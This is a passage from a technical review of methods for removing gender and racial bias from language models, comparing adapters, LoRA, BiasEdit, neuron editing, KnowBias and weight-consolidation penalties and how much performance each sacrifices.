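OpenWebText is a public imitation of the private collection OpenAI trained GPT-2 on. With this text, the gap in perplexity between the two methods shrank from 45.6 to 5.1. Training on short examples may also partly explain why Meade and colleagues found that further training on Wikipedia made GPT-2 worse at predicting Wikipedia. However, neither method removed much bias with OpenWebText, so the experiment does not show how much a larger reduction would have harmed performance.

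The learning rate may have contributed too. The researchers chose it by measuring the loss on held-out debiasing text, which could not show whether the model's predictions on other text had got worse. When they used the same procedure for racial bias, they chose a learning rate for whole-model fine-tuning that was ten times lower, and GPT-2's perplexity rose by 28%.

Freezing most of the model did not protect BERT's recall of facts. On one set of fill-in-the-blank questions, Google-RE, the right answer was among the untreated model's top ten guesses 28.7% of the time. This fell to 21.4% after whole-model fine-tuning and 22.0% when only adapters were trained. On another set, T-REx, it fell from 56.9% to 53.7% with whole-model fine-tuning and 51.7% with adapters. GPT-2 improved on both sets with either method, probably because Wikipedia contains many of the facts.

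In *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) trained adapters on just 500 sentences that ChatGPT had written to contradict stereotypes. In GPT-2, the stereotype score for race fell from 58.9 to 47.4, while the language modelling score fell only from 91.0 to 89.9. Adapters trained on Wikipedia text with racial terms swapped lowered the stereotype score only to 57.8, and the language modelling score to 89.0. The trade-off with ChatGPT's sentences was worse in BERT, and the researchers suspect the sentences were too unlike BERT's pre-training text.

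### Fewer parameters may just learn less

Training only low-rank adapters (LoRA) can still cause forgetting. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with adapters of six sizes, the largest with 32 times as many parameters as the smallest. One training set contained instructions with example answers (OpenOrca), and the other contained 100 recent news articles.

To measure forgetting, he compared the model's predictions on Wikipedia text with those of the original model. Forgetting increased with the number of trainable parameters and the number of training steps. But it depended mostly on how well the model had learned the new data. For the instruction data, the relationship was approximately

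forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

On the instruction data, each 0.1 reduction in the fine-tuning loss added about 0.17 to forgetting, largely regardless of the adapters' size. This linear relationship accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar one accounted for 97.4% on the news articles.

These results suggest that smaller adapters forget less mainly because they learn less. A restricted debiasing method could likewise preserve performance by removing less bias. GEEP and the adapters in Xie and Lukasiewicz's main experiment do not have this problem, since they did at least as well on the bias tests as whole-model training.

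Kalajdzievski's main experiments compare adapters only with other adapters, all of which acted throughout the model. GEEP changed only the embeddings of professions, so it could not alter the vectors for a sentence that didn't mention a profession. The number of trainable parameters may therefore matter less than how much text they affect.

Forgetting can also fail to show up in an accuracy score. After fine-tuning on the instruction data, Llama 2's accuracy on difficult school science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the original model only 67.2% of the time, having learned to answer some questions and forgotten how to answer others. Even with the smallest adapters, fine-tuning reduced the number of harmful requests it refused from 32 out of 50 to 16 with the instruction data and 24 with the news articles.

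### An equality term with most of the model frozen

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, applied a real equality term while keeping most of the model frozen. They trained small "editor" networks to turn the gradient of the equality term into an update for a few weight matrices, usually in the last two or three transformer layers. The equality term is

KL(S‖A) + KL(A‖S)

S and A are the model's predictions for the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a StereoSet sentence, such as the one that calls girls more "soft" or more "determined" than boys. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Using it in both directions treats the two versions alike. A second term, the retention loss, penalises any change in the model's predictions for the meaningless version, which uses "fish" instead.

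The table gives results on StereoSet's gender items. The researchers trained the editors on other StereoSet items with different words.

| Model | Stereotype score before | After | Language modelling score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6 | 49.4 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 69.3 | 48.6 | 94.6 | 89.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 70.2 | 46.2 | 93.6 | 84.8 |
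| Llama-3, 8 billion | 72.3 | 49.2 | 95.8 | 82.4 |

BiasEdit removed nearly all the measured preference for stereotypes in three of the models and slightly overcorrected Mistral. But the language modelling score fell by 5 to 13 points. The largest loss was in Llama-3, where BiasEdit changed only two layers.

The retention loss may be partly responsible. It keeps the probability of "fish" stable, but the probabilities of "soft" and "determined" can fall together without increasing either term of the loss. If they fall far enough, the model ranks "fish" above them and its language modelling score drops. Keeping the combined probability of the two meaningful words stable would address this more directly.

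Llama-3 lost less on general tests. Its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.9% on OpenBookQA (school science), from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and from 68.0% to 67.9% on COPA (cause and effect). Xu and colleagues also report that editing later layers harmed language modelling less than editing earlier ones. The main comparison doesn't include whole-model fine-tuning with the same equality term, so it cannot show how much damage freezing avoided.

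### Choosing which neurons to change

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) shows how much damage a very small change can do. A neuron here adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, to the model's internal representation. Some neurons make "woman" more likely and "man" less likely after "The nurse is a", but do the opposite after "The guard is a" because the number changes sign.

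The same study also found "general neurons" in the early layers, which respond to the marker that opens every text. Setting just two of these to zero in Llama-7B cut its reading comprehension score from 63.5% to 31.5% and its arithmetic score from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1. The damage spread because later neurons depended on these two.

Their own editing method picks 150 neurons that contribute to gender predictions, excluding those that act mainly at the opening marker. It then disables each candidate in turn, checks the effect on bias and arithmetic, and selects 50 to edit. The table compares this method in Llama-7B with an earlier way of choosing 50 neurons and with LoRA.

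| Test | Untreated | 50 neurons, new method | 50 neurons, earlier method | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet icat (higher is better) | 58.5 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Gap on paired pronoun sentences (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| School science | 70.7 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 62.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.5 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 55.5 |
| Arithmetic | 51.9 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 54.2 |

The earlier method produced the best icat score but nearly destroyed the model. Each set of 50 neurons is about 0.01% of the total, so the number of neurons changed does not predict the harm.

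The new method preserved performance but removed less bias than LoRA, narrowing the gap on the pronoun sentences by 15%, compared with 34% for LoRA. The training text may also have put LoRA at a disadvantage, because all 1,000 of its cases reversed the model's preferences, such as "The nurse is a man". It is unclear whether careful neuron editing would still preserve performance if it removed as much bias as LoRA did.

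KnowBias, the method that Pan, Raj and colleagues propose, changes no weights. They ask a model simple questions, such as whether gender influences problem-solving skills, and find the neurons that contribute most to the right answers. When the model runs, they multiply the activations of those neurons by a constant. This is meant to strengthen the model's knowledge of what bias is, without suppressing the neurons that produce biased answers.

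The researchers compared KnowBias with seven other methods, including BiasEdit and a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, using the gender-specific versions of those two methods. The icat scores come from the StereoSet items that use whole follow-up sentences, and the BBQ scores come from ambiguous questions. The last column gives the average accuracy on four sets of commonsense and science questions.

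| Method | StereoSet icat for gender (ideal 100) | BBQ bias for gender (ideal 0) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | −0.034 | 66.6 |
| KnowBias | 61.8 | −0.003 | 63.7 |
| BiasEdit | 61.3 | −0.010 | 50.0 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 60.5 | −0.017 | 46.7 |

The three methods have similar icat scores, yet parameter-efficient fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 20 points and KnowBias lowered it by 3. The methods match only approximately in bias, because icat also depends on language modelling and their BBQ scores differ. On CrowS-Pairs, another test for stereotypes, KnowBias slightly worsened this model's gender score. The effect of KnowBias on average accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.4 points in a smaller Llama to a loss of 2.5 points in Qwen3-4B.

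BiasEdit's loss of nearly 17 points here is much larger than the 2.3-point average that Xu and colleagues found on three general tests with Llama-3. The two groups used different versions of the model and mostly different tests. Still, a method that changes only a few layers can evidently do little harm or a lot, depending on how researchers apply it.

### Keeping the model near its original state

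Researchers can also limit changes to the model without freezing any parameters, by penalising each one for moving away from its original value. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, used elastic weight consolidation, which applies a larger penalty to parameters estimated to be more important. Their models translated English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. For example, the German translation of "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy" should use the feminine word for "doctor".

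In one study, fine-tuning translation models on only 388 sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", half with "his" and half with "her", greatly improved their choice of gender but reduced general translation quality. The models lost less quality, while still becoming less biased, when trained with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for general translation. A stronger penalty preserves more quality but leaves more bias.

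Saunders and Byrne avoided the trade-off by keeping both models. The original model writes a translation, and the debiased model then chooses among versions of it that differ only in their gender endings, so it does not need to translate well overall. The method improved gender accuracy by up to 30% with no loss of general translation quality.

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) fine-tuned models to correct biases in fact-checking and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the same improvement on the unbiased data, elastic weight consolidation caused less forgetting of the original data than ordinary fine-tuning. These were not gender biases, but the result shows that a distance penalty can do more than slow down learning.

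Other penalties limit changes in a model's predictions without directly restricting its parameters. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to prefer less biased rewrites of a sentence, with a divergence term that keeps its predictions close to those of a reference model. Arzaghi and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1 with almost no rise in perplexity. Freezing is therefore not the only way to keep the performance loss small, but nobody has compared it with a distance penalty using the same equality term and reduction in bias.

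Stopping training early also keeps a model near its starting point. Liu, Afshari and colleagues debiased BERT with CDA and then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from their biographies.

| Passes through the debiasing text | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.018 |
| 25 | 70.8% | 0.015 |
| 150 | 66.8% | 0.013 |

The first 25 passes produced 60% of the final bias reduction and about a quarter of the final loss. This agrees with the quadratic approximation, in which larger corrections cause disproportionately more loss, but the differences in bias are small enough for rounding to affect the proportions.

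Forgetting can also undo the debiasing. After 150 passes, BERT's StereoSet score was 53.2, and fine-tuning on three downstream tasks raised it to between 54.5 and 54.9. Liu, Afshari and colleagues then added a distance penalty for the attention heads that debiasing had made less biased, with more weight on those that mattered most for the task. With the penalty, the StereoSet score rose only to between 53.6 and 54.7, but scores on the tasks fell by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The penalty was least effective on the biographies, which the researchers attribute to the bias in that dataset.

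The remaining remedy is to make the fine-tuning text more like the original training data. Replay mixes in earlier data, but developers often keep that data private, so researchers need a substitute such as OpenWebText. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) proposes using a large language model to write fuller contexts for gender-swapped sentences and discarding the uncertain ones. It reports less bias and better language modelling across five types of model. This approach keeps the model's parameters trainable and addresses the narrow text that caused most of RoBERTa's loss.
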